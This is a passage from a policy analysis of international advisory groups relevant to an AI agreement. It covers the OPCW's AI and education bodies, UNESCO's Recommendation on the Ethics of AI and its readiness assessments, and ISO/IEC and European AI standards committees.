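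The evidence that the OPCW carried out these plans is patchy. According to the OPCW, the director-general told the board in 2016 that the laboratory had become more capable, which fits recommendation 11. Experts in 2015 considered chemical forensics, the attempt to trace a weapon to its source or production route, worth watching. It later received its own temporary working group, which was due to report in early 2026.

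Progress on handling information looks slower. In 2026 the group on AI was still recommending that the secretariat turn its old and new declarations into searchable data and review whether software could find inconsistencies in them. The secretariat may have improved its systems in the meantime, but after eleven years it had evidently not achieved the central aim of recommendation 3.

The pattern is roughly what one would expect given who had to act. The director-general could hire a chemist without reopening an argument between governments, but exempting a class of factories required states to agree on which industries deserved it, and each state had its own industry to consider.

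### The group on AI

The Scientific Advisory Board advised the OPCW in February 2023 to watch AI-assisted chemistry closely. The director-general announced a temporary working group in July 2024, and its mandate ran from 1 January to 31 December 2025. The group's final report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), appeared in March 2026. The process took three years, which is a long time for work on AI. The UN's AI panel produced its first brief much faster, although that brief covered one incident instead of a whole field.

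The group's 15 members came from 14 states, and three of them sat on the board. The chair, Catharina Müller-Buschbaum, worked for the consulting company Accenture. The group held one introductory meeting online and met three times in person, twice in The Hague and once in Shanghai. From March to November it also met online every two weeks. The members heard 26 presentations, including three from secretariat staff on what inspectors need.

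Four subgroups covered chemical synthesis and automation; data; prediction and sensors; and simulation and training. Each drafted findings in its own area, and the whole group then had to reach consensus on them. The members used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to combine their contributions into draft text for the report, which they reviewed. They described this process in an annex.

The group's main worry was that AI reduces the need for experience. Someone who wanted to make a nerve agent used to need a chemist who knew why a reaction fails and how to fix it. Software can now suggest how to make a molecule, including the ingredients and reaction conditions. Commercial "cloud laboratories" use robots to carry out instructions that customers send over the internet, and the group cited a RAND study that identified 15 providers. The most advanced systems also choose the next experiment. An inspector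 looking for specialised equipment and trained staff at a suspect's own site might therefore find neither. But the group added that automated laboratories were still mostly in advanced research centres.

Its 16 recommendations cover both this risk and the OPCW's own use of AI. The group recommended that the secretariat compile signs of misuse, such as odd patterns of questions on a synthesis platform, and share them with national authorities. It also wanted the secretariat to keep a list of companies that sell synthesis-planning tools and warn them about the risks. It recommended using an AI system to read declarations, with an expert approving each record, and training inspectors in simulated chemical plants. For states, it recommended a training programme and a "twinning" scheme to pair countries advanced in AI with less advanced ones.

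The group recognised that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. It suggested that the organisation contribute to certification standards and keep talking to developers. This is sensible, but it leaves the OPCW dependent on companies' goodwill, because a firm that offers its software to anonymous customers has no duty to answer the organisation's enquiries.

One member of the group worked for Google DeepMind and another for Chemical.AI, which makes synthesis-planning software. A colleague from Chemical.AI also spoke at the Shanghai meeting. Such people bring useful knowledge, but they were advising the OPCW on how to treat their own industry. The board's terms of reference provide for members to disclose activities that might affect their impartiality. Because the group has so many outside members, it would be better to publish those disclosures, as the ozone panels do.

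The board and the director-general were to decide whether the group should continue. By late 2026, no known reply had set out a plan for each recommendation, as one did in 2015. Some related work is under way. Zhou (2026), in *我国将打造更多禁化武履约领域人工智能公共产品*, reports on a four-day course on AI and chemical safety in Hangzhou, where nearly 50 people from 31 countries attended lectures, a tabletop exercise and site visits. It was the second course of its kind, so the group's report probably did not prompt it.

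### The Hague Ethical Guidelines

Germany proposed ethical guidelines for chemists to the conference of the parties in December 2014. According to the OPCW, the conference endorsed the idea and immediately referred it to scientists and industry. Alejandra Suárez, an Argentine chemist and former chair of the Scientific Advisory Board, led two workshops in The Hague in March and September 2015. The OPCW reports more than 30 participants from over 20 countries, while the ICCA, an international association of chemical companies, gives 39 from 29 countries.

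The chemists finished within a year, probably because governments had handed over the drafting and didn't have to approve each word. Delegates to the Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, have struggled to agree on one sentence about a similar text.

The core element of the OPCW's *The Hague Ethical Guidelines* is that achievements in chemistry should benefit humankind and protect the environment. This principle is so general that it would seldom settle a hard case, but other elements are more specific. Chemists should know that chemicals have several uses, including as weapons. They should protect chemicals and equipment from theft, know the relevant laws and report misuse to the authorities. Supervisors should make sure that their staff don't use the laboratory for harmful purposes.

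The guidelines are not binding under the treaty. Universities, companies and professional societies can draw on them to write their own codes, which need not mention chemical weapons. A code can be a statement of ideals, like a doctor's oath, or part of an employment contract. An employer could dismiss a chemist who broke a code in their contract, so the guidelines can acquire some force through private law.

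There is evidence that other organisations took up the guidelines. The international chemistry union, IUPAC, endorsed them. In 2016, 30 scientists from 18 countries used them to draft a Global Chemists' Code of Ethics at a workshop in Kuala Lumpur, which the American Chemical Society organised and the US State Department funded (OPCW, 2016). So the first document based on the guidelines was another voluntary code. It would be better evidence if a company had changed its contracts or a chemist had refused a suspicious order because of the guidelines, but no such case seems to be on record.

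### From an education group to an education board

The OPCW's work on education, like its work on verification, began with a temporary working group of the Scientific Advisory Board, which reported in November 2014. The director-general agreed with the group's recommendations, set up a task force in the secretariat, and in May 2015 proposed a permanent board to the executive council. The Advisory Board on Education and Outreach was created that year, and its first members took office in January 2016. This is the clearest case in the OPCW of a temporary group leading to a permanent body.

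The director-general appointed 15 members, balanced by region. Arms Control Law's *CWC 20th anniversary* counts three from Africa, four from Asia, two from Eastern Europe, two from Latin America and four from the group of Western and other states. Some were not chemists, which was wise because teaching students about nerve agents takes different skills from understanding how the agents work.

The education board advises on strategies, messages and partnerships, and can also advise states on request. *The Advisory Board on Education and Outreach (ABEO)*, published by the OPCW, gives the board's goal as making education effective, sustainable and cost-effective, drawing on the latest educational theory and practice. In 2024 the board discussed how to reach young people. In November 2025 its chair told the conference about a new academic network for teaching about the convention, which had just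 met in The Hague with French support (OPCW, 2025).

The secretariat and its partners produce most of the materials, including online courses and leaflets. The OPCW has also run "Science for Diplomats" workshops, which are closer than school posters to what an AI agreement would need. In 2018 the education board asked states to pay for updating the online courses and translating them into at least the six official languages, according to The Trench, a website on chemical and biological weapons. Online courses are cheap to launch, but they need revising whenever the technology or the rules change.

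Little is known about how well any of this works. No known published study has tested whether a chemist who took a course would recognise a suspicious order a year later. The OPCW could measure the effect on officials, because it already records errors and mismatches in declarations. If a country made fewer mistakes after its staff took a course, and similar countries did not, the course probably helped. The director-general's 2015 plan listed fewer discrepancies as an expected result of several recommendations, but not of the work on education.

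### Why only inspection has powers of its own

Chemical companies do not normally let foreign officials inspect their plants and take samples. Inspections therefore require a treaty that obliges governments to grant access, trained inspectors whose findings other states will believe, and annual funding. States accepted this burden because their rivals did too. They do not have to make a comparable concession for people to read guidelines or take a course.

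The division makes sense for ethics. The convention already obliges each party to make its prohibitions part of national criminal law, so a chemist who makes a chemical weapon can go to prison regardless of any ethical code. The guidelines cover earlier conduct that is harder to define, such as how carefully to question a customer. Enforcing a duty to benefit humankind would require an international official to judge the purpose of ordinary research. Governments would be unlikely to agree to that, and scientists would have good reason to fear it.

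The case is weaker for education. Governments control their own schools, so it is reasonable that an organisation in The Hague can only advise them. But teaching officials to complete declarations is part of verification. When a country leaves out a factory because its staff misread the rules, the omission looks the same to other states as a deliberate one. Training that prevents such mistakes saves inspectors' time and avoids false suspicion, so it should have the same secure funding as the inspections.

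Funding is also the main weakness in the arrangements for scientific advice. The European Union and the United States paid for the group on AI, and China hosted one of its meetings. All three have large interests in AI. There is no sign that they influenced the findings, but donors can affect which subjects get a group and can withdraw their funding. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, reports that the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. The US government is therefore unlikely to protect an advisory group's travel budget.

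## UNESCO's ethics committees and the Recommendation on AI

In November 2021, the 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. The Recommendation is not binding, and UNESCO has no inspectors. UNESCO has since helped dozens of governments assess how ready they are to follow the Recommendation, and has published frameworks for teaching about AI in schools. Some governments have changed their policies after an assessment, but it is hard to tell how much UNESCO influenced those changes.

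### Two committees for bioethics

UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee, which dates from 1993, consists of 36 independent experts who follow progress in the life sciences. According to the *IBC newsletter* of the Romanian National Commission for UNESCO, UNESCO created the Intergovernmental Bioethics Committee in 1998 as it formalised its cooperation with governments. UNESCO's General Conference, the meeting of all its members, elects the 36 states that sit on this second committee.

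The experts adopt their advice by consensus and submit it to UNESCO's director-general, who passes it to the member states, the executive board and the General Conference, as the UK National Commission for UNESCO explains. The governments' committee meets at least once every two years to examine the advice. It tells the experts its opinions and also sends these to the director-general with proposals for follow-up, according to Kooperation international's *IGBC*. The director-general forwards these to the same recipients.

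Governments can therefore disagree with the experts without rewriting their text, and readers can tell whose opinion is whose. Both are harder with the climate panel's line-by-line approval and the Council of Europe's mixed groups. But this separation also means that no government has committed itself to the experts' advice. States still have to negotiate the wording when UNESCO wants them to adopt a text as their own.

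A third body, the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology, covers other fields of science and has no matching committee of governments. In 2019 it carried out a preliminary study of how AI would affect education, science, culture and communication. That November the General Conference asked for a recommendation on AI within two years. UNESCO set up a temporary group to draft it instead of using one of its permanent committees.

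### Drafting the Recommendation

The director-general appointed 24 independent experts from all regions in March 2020. They met online because of the pandemic and wrote a first version in about six weeks. UNESCO then held public consultations from June to August. More than 800 people and organisations responded online, and about 1,000 people took part in regional meetings and workshops. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reports more than 50,000 comments in total.

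The experts finished revising the text by 7 September. They had received over 2,000 comments per group member and had little more than a month to deal with them, so they can hardly have considered each one closely.

Forty-eight states then sent written comments, and UNESCO's staff spent two months working them into the draft. In April 2021, technical and legal experts from 102 states began negotiating online. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021) records that the first five-day session covered only a very small part of the text. The chair, Kuwait's ambassador Adam Al Mulla, therefore arranged informal talks on twelve days over three weeks, and 130 experts from 70 countries used them to discuss more than 300 amendments.

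Al Mulla had persuaded the delegates to discuss only substantive amendments, and later refused new proposals that missed the deadline, including one each from Iran and Russia. The informal talks could not make decisions, so any state could reopen a paragraph at the formal session in June. A few states did, but delegates approved most paragraphs unchanged.

The delegates worked by consensus, but no single state had a veto. When one or two states made a proposal that the others disliked, the others rejected it and the rapporteur noted the objection. The report describes some proposals as "rejected by consensus". Delegates to the Biological Weapons Convention have also used informal talks, with much less success. One probable reason is that UNESCO's text was not binding. Another is that the General Conference can adopt a recommendation by simple majority, so a state that held out in June could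 have lost a vote in November. The conference adopted the text on 23 November 2021.

### What changed between the drafts

The experts had written that human dignity did not depend on sex, religion, sexual orientation, gender identity and other characteristics. Governments could not agree on the list in April and did not approve a working group's compromise in the full meeting, but they later adopted it. The compromise adds race, colour and descent to the list and leaves out sexual orientation and gender identity. It ends with "any other grounds", so each state can decide whether to read those two into it.

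Another change strengthened the text. The experts' draft did not mention mass surveillance or social scoring, in which a government rates people on their behaviour. The adopted text states that "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes", according to Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*.

Governments also gave human rights law a firmer place. In *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021), Global Partners Digital, a group that works on human rights and technology, had warned in April that states might use a vague set of "ethical values" to avoid their existing legal duties. Several delegations shared this worry and insisted that human rights law come first, with ethics as guidance where technology moves quickly. In August, the group judged the final text more clearly based on human rights, though it still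 contained undefined terms such as "quality of life".

In April the group also complained that the draft made around 100 recommendations to governments without ranking them. Advice on human oversight was as prominent as advice on AI in museums. A committee that works by consensus easily produces such a list, because adding a delegation's favourite subject is easier than telling the delegation that its subject is less important than another's.

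The experts had recommended that states apply the text. At Russia's request, governments added that they would do so "on a voluntary basis". Several delegates thought this was already obvious, and the addition probably had little legal effect. But any government that ignored the Recommendation could quote the phrase to justify doing so.

### The readiness and impact assessments

The Recommendation gave UNESCO the task of developing two tools. Russia objected that evaluation was not UNESCO's job. Other states replied that UNESCO would work only with "interested Member States", a phrase they had already added to the experts' wording. UNESCO launched both tools in Prague in December 2022.

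The readiness assessment examines a whole country in five parts, covering law, society and culture, science and education, the economy, and technical infrastructure. Researchers collect facts such as spending on research and the number of people with computing skills, consult officials, companies, academics and civil society, and write a report with recommendations. In Chile, UNESCO hired a local consulting firm, which worked with the government and finished in under a year, according to the Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial. Chile was the first country to publish its report. India's report, launched in February 2026, drew on consultations with more than 600 people, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI*.

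The ethical impact assessment examines a single AI system, usually one that a public body is considering buying or building. Officials first state what the system is for, whom it would affect and whether a simpler method would do. They then consider possible harms under headings such as fairness, privacy and human oversight. The assessment resembles the Council of Europe's method for assessing risks to human rights.

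Far more countries have used the readiness assessment than the other tool. UNESCO (2025) reported that the assessment was under way in over 70 countries, while a project funded by the European Commission was piloting both tools in 18. The table gives some of the findings. Cambodia's come from the OECD's *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026), and the others from UNESCO.

| Country | Finding |
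|---|---|
| Chile | Ministries did not coordinate clearly on data; no policy on AI and the environment |
| Senegal | Women make up fewer than 30% of students in science and technology |
| South Africa | 15% of people have basic computing skills, against about 44% worldwide |
| Indonesia | Research and development receives 0.2% of GDP |
| Kenya | 17% of people in rural areas have internet access, against 44% in towns |
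| Cambodia | No finished national AI strategy; responsibilities split between institutions |

Most of these findings concern a country's capacity to use AI, partly because UNESCO was answering a UN commission's questions about science and innovation. A development agency might have reported them without relying on any ethical text. Some findings do raise ethical problems. In Senegal, farming and environmental tools trained on data from French-speaking cities worked badly in the countryside and in local languages, where the need for them may have been greatest.

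A government has to agree to an assessment and help carry it out, so it is more likely to read the result but less likely to invite awkward questions about its own surveillance. In their draft, the experts had also proposed an index comparing countries' policies. This might have embarrassed some governments into acting, but the readiness assessment does not rank countries.

No known independent evaluation has measured whether either tool changed what governments do. The UN Joint Inspection Unit (2026) reviewed UNESCO as a whole and found that the organization had improved its evaluation practices but did not yet systematically use the findings in its planning.

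### From an ethics text to the classroom

Under the Recommendation, states should develop AI ethics curricula for all levels of education. Governments debated which languages the materials should be in and settled on local languages, including indigenous ones. Russia was concerned that this wording might leave out other minorities.

In September 2024 UNESCO published two frameworks that a ministry could use to write such a curriculum. The one for students lists 12 competencies in four areas: a human-centred mindset, ethics, AI techniques, and AI system design. Students progress from understanding to applying to creating. In ethics, for instance, they first learn the main issues, then practise using AI safely and responsibly, and finally learn to build ethical considerations into a system's design. The framework for teachers has 15 competencies in five areas, including teaching with AI and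 using it for their own professional learning.

Ethics is thus taught in the same course as the technical material rather than in a lecture at the end. UNESCO had found that only seven countries had an AI framework or training programme for teachers in 2022, so the frameworks were clearly needed. They list competencies, but each ministry still has to write lessons, train teachers and find time in the school week. A country with few computers in its schools will struggle with the most advanced level.

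A less well-known UNESCO publication from 2022 may be more useful for an AI agreement, because it sets out what the civil servants who would have to fill in a country's declarations need to know about AI and digital technology.

### Effects on national law

Critics object that ethics bodies produce principles without consequences. Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that some of the states that had just adopted the provision against mass surveillance were known to practise it. UNESCO's constitution obliges members to report on what they have done about its recommendations, but states face no penalty for reporting nothing of value. No government is known to have ended a surveillance programme because of the Recommendation.

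Defenders reply that shared terms and assessments gradually shape national law. In *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021), AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on automated decisions, welcomed language on surveillance that was missing from the European Commission's draft AI law. UNESCO reports that in 2024 it helped 60 states integrate the Recommendation's principles into their laws and policies, but this figure does not show how many of them passed a law or what those laws contained.

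Chile is the best example for defenders of UNESCO's assessment. In May 2024, after its assessment, the government updated its national AI policy and sent an AI bill to Congress. The assessment may have helped officials choose priorities and given ministries a reason to talk to each other, but it was probably not the main source of the bill. Chile already had an AI policy in 2021, before the assessment existed, and the bill sorts AI systems by risk in much the same way as the European Union's AI Act.

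The AI Act's ban on social scoring is also weak evidence of UNESCO's influence. The European Commission proposed the ban in April 2021, several days before governments began negotiating UNESCO's text. If either influenced the other, UNESCO more likely borrowed from the Commission.

The assessments have also been concentrated in certain regions. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, cites work with nearly 60 countries, largely in Africa, the Caribbean and Latin America. Governments there may well benefit most from outside help, but companies elsewhere develop most of the advanced AI that people there use. Companies in general have not adopted the principles very thoroughly either. According to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*, UNESCO found in 2026 that 31% of companies claimed to have AI training programmes,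 but only 12% offered structured training with comprehensive coverage.

On this evidence, the objection holds for powerful governments that don't want to change. The reply is more convincing for governments that want to regulate AI but lack staff, because an assessment gives them a list of gaps and someone to help fill them.

### The American withdrawal

The United States will leave UNESCO on 31 December 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. again withdraws from UNESCO, citing anti-Israel bias and "woke" causes* (2025). Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's director-general, said she deeply regretted the decision, as reported in UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency* (2025).

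The US withdrawal will hardly affect the Recommendation itself. The United States left UNESCO in 2018 and rejoined in 2023, so it was not a member in 2021 and only observed the negotiations. But of the two leading AI powers, only China will now have a vote if members revise the text. Brookings' *As the US steps out of UNESCO, China steps up* (2026) argues that the United States risks ceding ground to China and losing a chance to learn from other countries.

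UNESCO will also lose about 8% of its budget. Digital Watch's *UNESCO Executive Board* describes significant financial pressure even before the American departure takes effect. The readiness assessments are partly protected because outside donors pay for many of them. Japan has funded 24, the European Commission's project covers 18 countries, and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, has funded or promised 15. If no country appears twice, that is 57 of the 70 or so assessments. So UNESCO can probably keep starting assessments without American money, but it may find it harder to pay the permanent staff who would return a few years later to see whether anything had changed.

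## The ISO/IEC committee on AI standards

UNESCO's principles on AI are too general for an engineer or an auditor to apply directly. SC 42, a joint subcommittee of two Geneva-based organisations, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), writes more detailed instructions. It approves its main standards by large majorities, so no single country can block one, but a standard often takes three years or more. A European committee with a similar task has fallen so far behind that the European Commission proposed postponing part of the EU's AI Act.

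### Members and groups

SC 42 first met in Beijing in April 2018. Its members are national standards bodies, one per country. China's is a government agency, while the American one, ANSI, is a private organisation. *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2025) reports 49 voting members and 26 observers in September 2025, up from 33 and 17 four years earlier. *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan 2022* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2022) lists the United States, China and Russia as voting members. SC 42 therefore gives American and Chinese engineers a rare chance to write technical texts on AI together.

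More than 800 experts contribute to the work. Most of them write standards in five permanent working groups:

- foundations, which covers terminology and management systems
- data, including how to measure its quality
- trustworthiness, which covers bias, robustness and ways of explaining a system's outputs
- use cases and applications, which has collected more than 185 examples of AI in use
- computational methods, including how to measure a model's performance

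SC 42 also has six joint groups with other committees, on testing, healthcare, functional safety, language processing, certification and finance. The finance group, for example, has one convenor from SC 42 and another from ISO's committee on financial services. A seventh joint group, on how an organisation's leaders should oversee its use of AI, closed in April 2022 after publishing its only standard.

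None of these groups focuses mainly on ethics or education, though the trustworthiness group does much of the work on ethics. For education, SC 42 shares its documents with two committees on learning, according to ISO. The groups on testing and certification come closest to verification. Agreed test methods could reduce the differences in settings that affected the safety institutes' joint model tests. But auditors normally visit companies that have asked for a certificate, rather than companies that are trying to conceal something.

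### ISO/IEC 42001 from proposal to publication

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, which consists of the policies, responsibilities and checks that control how an organisation develops or uses AI. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets the standard. The certificate covers the organisation's procedures and doesn't show that any particular AI model is safe.

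SC 42 set up an advisory group in October 2019 to consider such a standard, according to its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). It approved a study justifying the project the following April. SC 42 completed approval of the project on 26 August 2020 and assigned it to the working group on foundations (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, *SC 42 Business Plan 2021*, 2021). Approval alone can take months; for a later proposal, national bodies had twelve weeks to vote (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, *New Work Item Proposal*, 2024).

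The table shows every stage. AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* gives the dates for the draft and for publication. The cover of the final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), gives the dates of the final ballot.

| Stage | Who decides | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | SC 42, at its full meetings | October 2019 to April 2020 |
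| Proposal | Ballot of SC 42's national members | Approved 26 August 2020 |
| Working draft | Experts in the working group, by consensus | From August 2020 |
| Committee draft | SC 42, by consensus after national bodies comment | Under way by September 2021 |
| Draft international standard | Ballot of national bodies, 75% of votes cast | From 9 November 2022 |
| Final draft | Ballot of national bodies, 75% of votes cast | 6 October to 1 December 2023 |
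| Publication | ISO and IEC | 18 December 2023 |

The working group decides by consensus rather than by ballot. National bodies nominate the experts, who take part as individuals and don't cast national votes. An editor writes a draft, the experts send comments, and the group works through them. In standards work, consensus means that no important interest still opposes the draft on a substantial point. A single expert therefore has no veto, unlike a single state in the talks on biological weapons. The convenor judges whether a remaining objection is serious enough to hold up the draft.

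Countries vote on a draft international standard through their national bodies, and at least 75% of the bodies that vote must approve it (ISO, 2022). The final draft has to pass the same test. If 40 bodies voted, 30 would have to approve, so 11 could block the standard. An expert who lost an argument in the working group could try to persuade a national body to vote against the text, but in this example ten others would have to do the same to block it.

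ISO/IEC 42001 took three years and four months from approval to publication. The draft stage began in November 2022, about two-thirds of the way through. Experts who could attend the early meetings probably had the most influence, because the final ballot was essentially a choice to accept or reject a finished text.

ChatGPT appeared three weeks after the draft stage began, but this mattered less because the standard covers procedures rather than a particular technique. Other projects have taken longer. In February 2021, SC 42 approved work on a specification for explaining AI outputs, which it published in September 2025. Slides from SC 42 show that this project received a nine-month extension, although the experts had settled the comments with "strong consensus". The standard for auditors who certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001 came out in July 2025, nineteen months after ISO/IEC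 42001 itself.

### How the groups avoid contradicting each other

The simplest safeguard against inconsistency between groups is a shared vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, which SC 42 published in July 2022. While drafting it, the foundations group replaced five definitions of artificial intelligence with one. Other groups refer to the vocabulary instead of writing their own definitions. For instance, the specification on explaining AI outputs uses the vocabulary's account of an AI system's life cycle. ISO normally sells its standards, but SC 42 supported a request to make this one free to read.

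However, a shared vocabulary needs updating as AI changes. In April 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) gave itself 36 months to amend the current vocabulary and aimed to publish the amendment in October 2026. In the meantime, a group working on a newer kind of AI has to use the existing terms more broadly or invent its own.

SC 42 also has more than 85 liaisons with other committees and outside organisations, which can read its documents and comment but can't vote. It works more closely with some of these partners. For example, it planned a joint ballot on a series of specifications for functional safety, which concerns whether equipment stays safe when something fails. SC 42, an IEC committee on industrial systems and the European AI committee would all vote on the same text, so none could approve a conflicting version.

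The chair, Wael William Diab, works with a leadership team of convenors, secretaries and editors. They hold regular calls, try to keep meetings from overlapping, and look for problems that affect several groups. Each group writes a yearly plan using a template from the chair. Some people hold posts in two groups. Aditya Mohan, for example, is secretary of the trustworthiness group and a convenor of the finance group.

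SC 42 had 61 active projects in September 2025, far too many for one person to follow, so it has to rely on coordinators to notice conflicts. Members of the UN's AI panel, by contrast, can read every group's drafts. SC 42's members have usually settled their differences before they all meet. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) contains 34 resolutions, which passed unanimously unless otherwise noted.

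### The European committee and the AI Act

CEN and CENELEC are standards organisations whose members are the national bodies of 34 European countries. In 2023 the European Commission asked them for standards to support the AI Act, and their joint committee, JTC 21, is writing them. These standards can have more legal force than those from SC 42. The Commission first reviews each standard against the Act. If it then publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow the standard are presumed to meet the corresponding requirements, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

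JTC 21 has five working groups, which cover strategy, operational aspects, engineering, foundational and societal aspects, and cybersecurity. CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* reports that more than 300 experts from 24 countries took part in JTC 21's May 2025 meeting, along with over 1,000 specialists from national committees.

The committee can reuse some of SC 42's work. The committee's group on operational aspects took up ISO/IEC 42001 in February 2025, and a German draft was available that October, according to DIN's *Information technology*. But the AI Act contains requirements that existing international work doesn't cover. Adam Leon Smith, a convenor of SC 42's testing group, lists this gap among the causes of delay, along with the complexity of the standards, limited resources, a timetable that was tight from the start, and the need for consensus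 in one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. In a separate article, Smith describes heated disputes over working methods, governance and who may take part.

The standards were due by August 2025, but Euronews (2025) reported in April of that year that they would not be ready until 2026. In October 2025, the boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures, which aimed to make the main standards available by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes one of these measures, which was to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts.

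The boards also reduced the number of stages before publication. According to the law firm CMS, several members of JTC 21 warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. A small group can write faster, but it might drop a compromise that experts outside the group had spent a year negotiating, and those experts would have fewer chances to restore it.

The measures were not enough to meet the new target. Several standards are now expected only by April 2027, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*.

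The delay has affected the AI Act, whose rules for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act High-Risk Rules Timeline Fractures* reports that in November 2025 the Commission proposed linking that date to the availability of standards and official guidance. CADE now refers to a 2027 deadline and says the Commission is drafting fallback guidelines in case the standards are not ready by then.

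JTC 21 cannot change laws, but its delay gave the Commission a reason to propose changing one. Companies that disliked the high-risk rules stood to gain from slow progress on the standards, though there is no evidence here that any company deliberately slowed the work. Writing the fallback guidelines at the beginning would have been safer because these companies would then have gained less from delay.

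### Who can afford to take part

Critics argue that companies dominate standards committees because they can pay for experts' time. ISO and IEC don't pay the experts, so the experts or their employers have to bear the cost. Someone who followed ISO/IEC 42001 from approval to publication would have had seven full meetings of SC 42 to attend, each lasting about a week or longer, plus calls in between. SC 42 has listed "call fatigue" among its problems. A large software company can make committee work part of an employee's job, but a small charity would find that difficult.

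Attendance figures suggest that travel is part of the obstacle. SC 42's meetings drew about 150 people before the pandemic and more than 250 when they moved online. Growing interest in AI may explain some of the increase. The committee now holds hybrid meetings, and about half the participants attend online.

The number of experts who work for companies is harder to establish. SC 42's business plan lists each officer's national body but not their employer, whereas the ozone panels, which also include industry engineers, publish their members' interests. A complaint to the European Ombudsman about JTC 21 covered similar issues, including CEN and CENELEC's transparency rules and the range of experts on the committee.

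The business plan shows that, of the 15 convenors in SC 42's current working groups and joint groups, one comes from China's national body and one from South Africa's. The other 13 come from the national bodies of Australia, Japan, the United States and western European countries, although developing countries make up a third of the membership.

Defenders of the system can point out that each country has one vote, however many experts it sends, and that a standard needs support from three-quarters of those voting. The public can sometimes comment too. For example, anyone with a free account on the British standards body's website could read the draft of ISO/IEC 42001 and comment on it until 2 January 2023. SC 42's liaisons include Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and a body for small businesses. Engineers from industry also know which requirements a company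 could carry out.

These replies answer only part of the criticism. The ballots make it hard for one company to force a standard through, but a multinational can influence more than one vote by taking part in several national bodies. Consumer groups and unions have no vote through their liaisons, and the public comments only after most of the drafting is done. Companies therefore probably have more influence over how standards are worded than over whether standards pass. Publishing the names of experts' employers would let outsiders test this, and paying for the time of experts without a corporate employer would make the drafting more balanced.

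### Ethical choices in technical documents

Another criticism is that technical committees settle ethical questions where few people see them. SC 42 needed permission to deal with such questions because ISO's management board had excluded "societal concerns" from the committee's programme. At the Beijing meeting in 2018, members asked the board to lift the exclusion, while accepting that the term was very broad and partly outside their remit. The board agreed.

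The trustworthiness group later wrote an overview of ethical and societal concerns. SC 42 published it in August 2022 with a statement that it was "not intended to advocate for any specific set of values". That position is sensible for an overview but difficult to maintain in a standard that people are meant to follow.

SC 42 has published a specification on treating "unwanted bias" in AI systems, which requires a decision about which bias is unwanted. Suppose a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan. The bank could try to approve the same share of men and women, or to make mistakes equally often for both. If the two groups repay at different rates, a useful system generally can't do both. A standard that required one of these measures would be making a statistical choice that also affected who could borrow money.

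Supporters of SC 42's approach can reply that many of its standards leave such choices open. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to have procedures, and the guidance on impact assessment helps it identify and record how an AI system may affect people. This avoids imposing one committee's values on every country, but it leaves the bank to choose the measure, and its customers may know even less about that decision than about a draft standard.

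In Europe, the Commission provides a further check by comparing a standard with the law before the standard gains its special legal effect. The Commission can identify a standard that is weaker than the Act, but its review is less useful where the Act is vague, because there is no clear rule to compare the standard with. The criticism is therefore strongest for standards that fill gaps in a law. A committee could list these choices separately in each draft, so that national bodies and legislators know which clauses go beyond technical matters.

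## How verification, ethics and education groups could be organised in an AI agreement

Eleven existing or former groups offer models for an AI agreement. Each of them left the decision on its work to someone else.

| Group | Mandate from | Members | Decision rule | Output | Recipient | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban: scientific experts | Conference on Disarmament | Government-appointed scientists | Unanimity | Network design, three tests | The same conference | 20 years |
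| Biological weapons: current working group | Review conference | All parties | Consensus | Recommendations on seven subjects | Review conference | 2023–2026 |
| Chemical weapons: group on AI | Director-general | 15 experts | Consensus | 16 recommendations | Science board, then director-general | One year |
| Chemical weapons: education board | The OPCW | 15 people chosen by the director-general | Advice only; staff and states decide | Advice on teaching | Secretariat and states | Permanent |
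| Ozone treaty: methyl bromide committee | Parties | About 20 experts, some from industry | Consensus, with minority views recorded | Advice on exemptions | Parties | Permanent |
| Climate panel: working groups | Governments | Volunteer scientists | Governments approve summaries line by line | Assessments | Governments | Permanent |
| UN AI panel: seven groups | The panel | The panel's 40 members | Broad consensus | Chapters of one report | Governments | Until the panel closes them |
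| GPAI: four groups | Steering committee | Outside experts | No government approval needed | Reports and projects | Nobody in particular | 2020–2024 |
| AI safety institutes: joint tests | The institutes | Government testers | Testers compare results | Scores and methods | The institutes | One test |
| UNESCO: AI ethics drafters | Director-general | 24 independent experts | Experts draft, states renegotiate | Draft recommendation | Member states | About six months |
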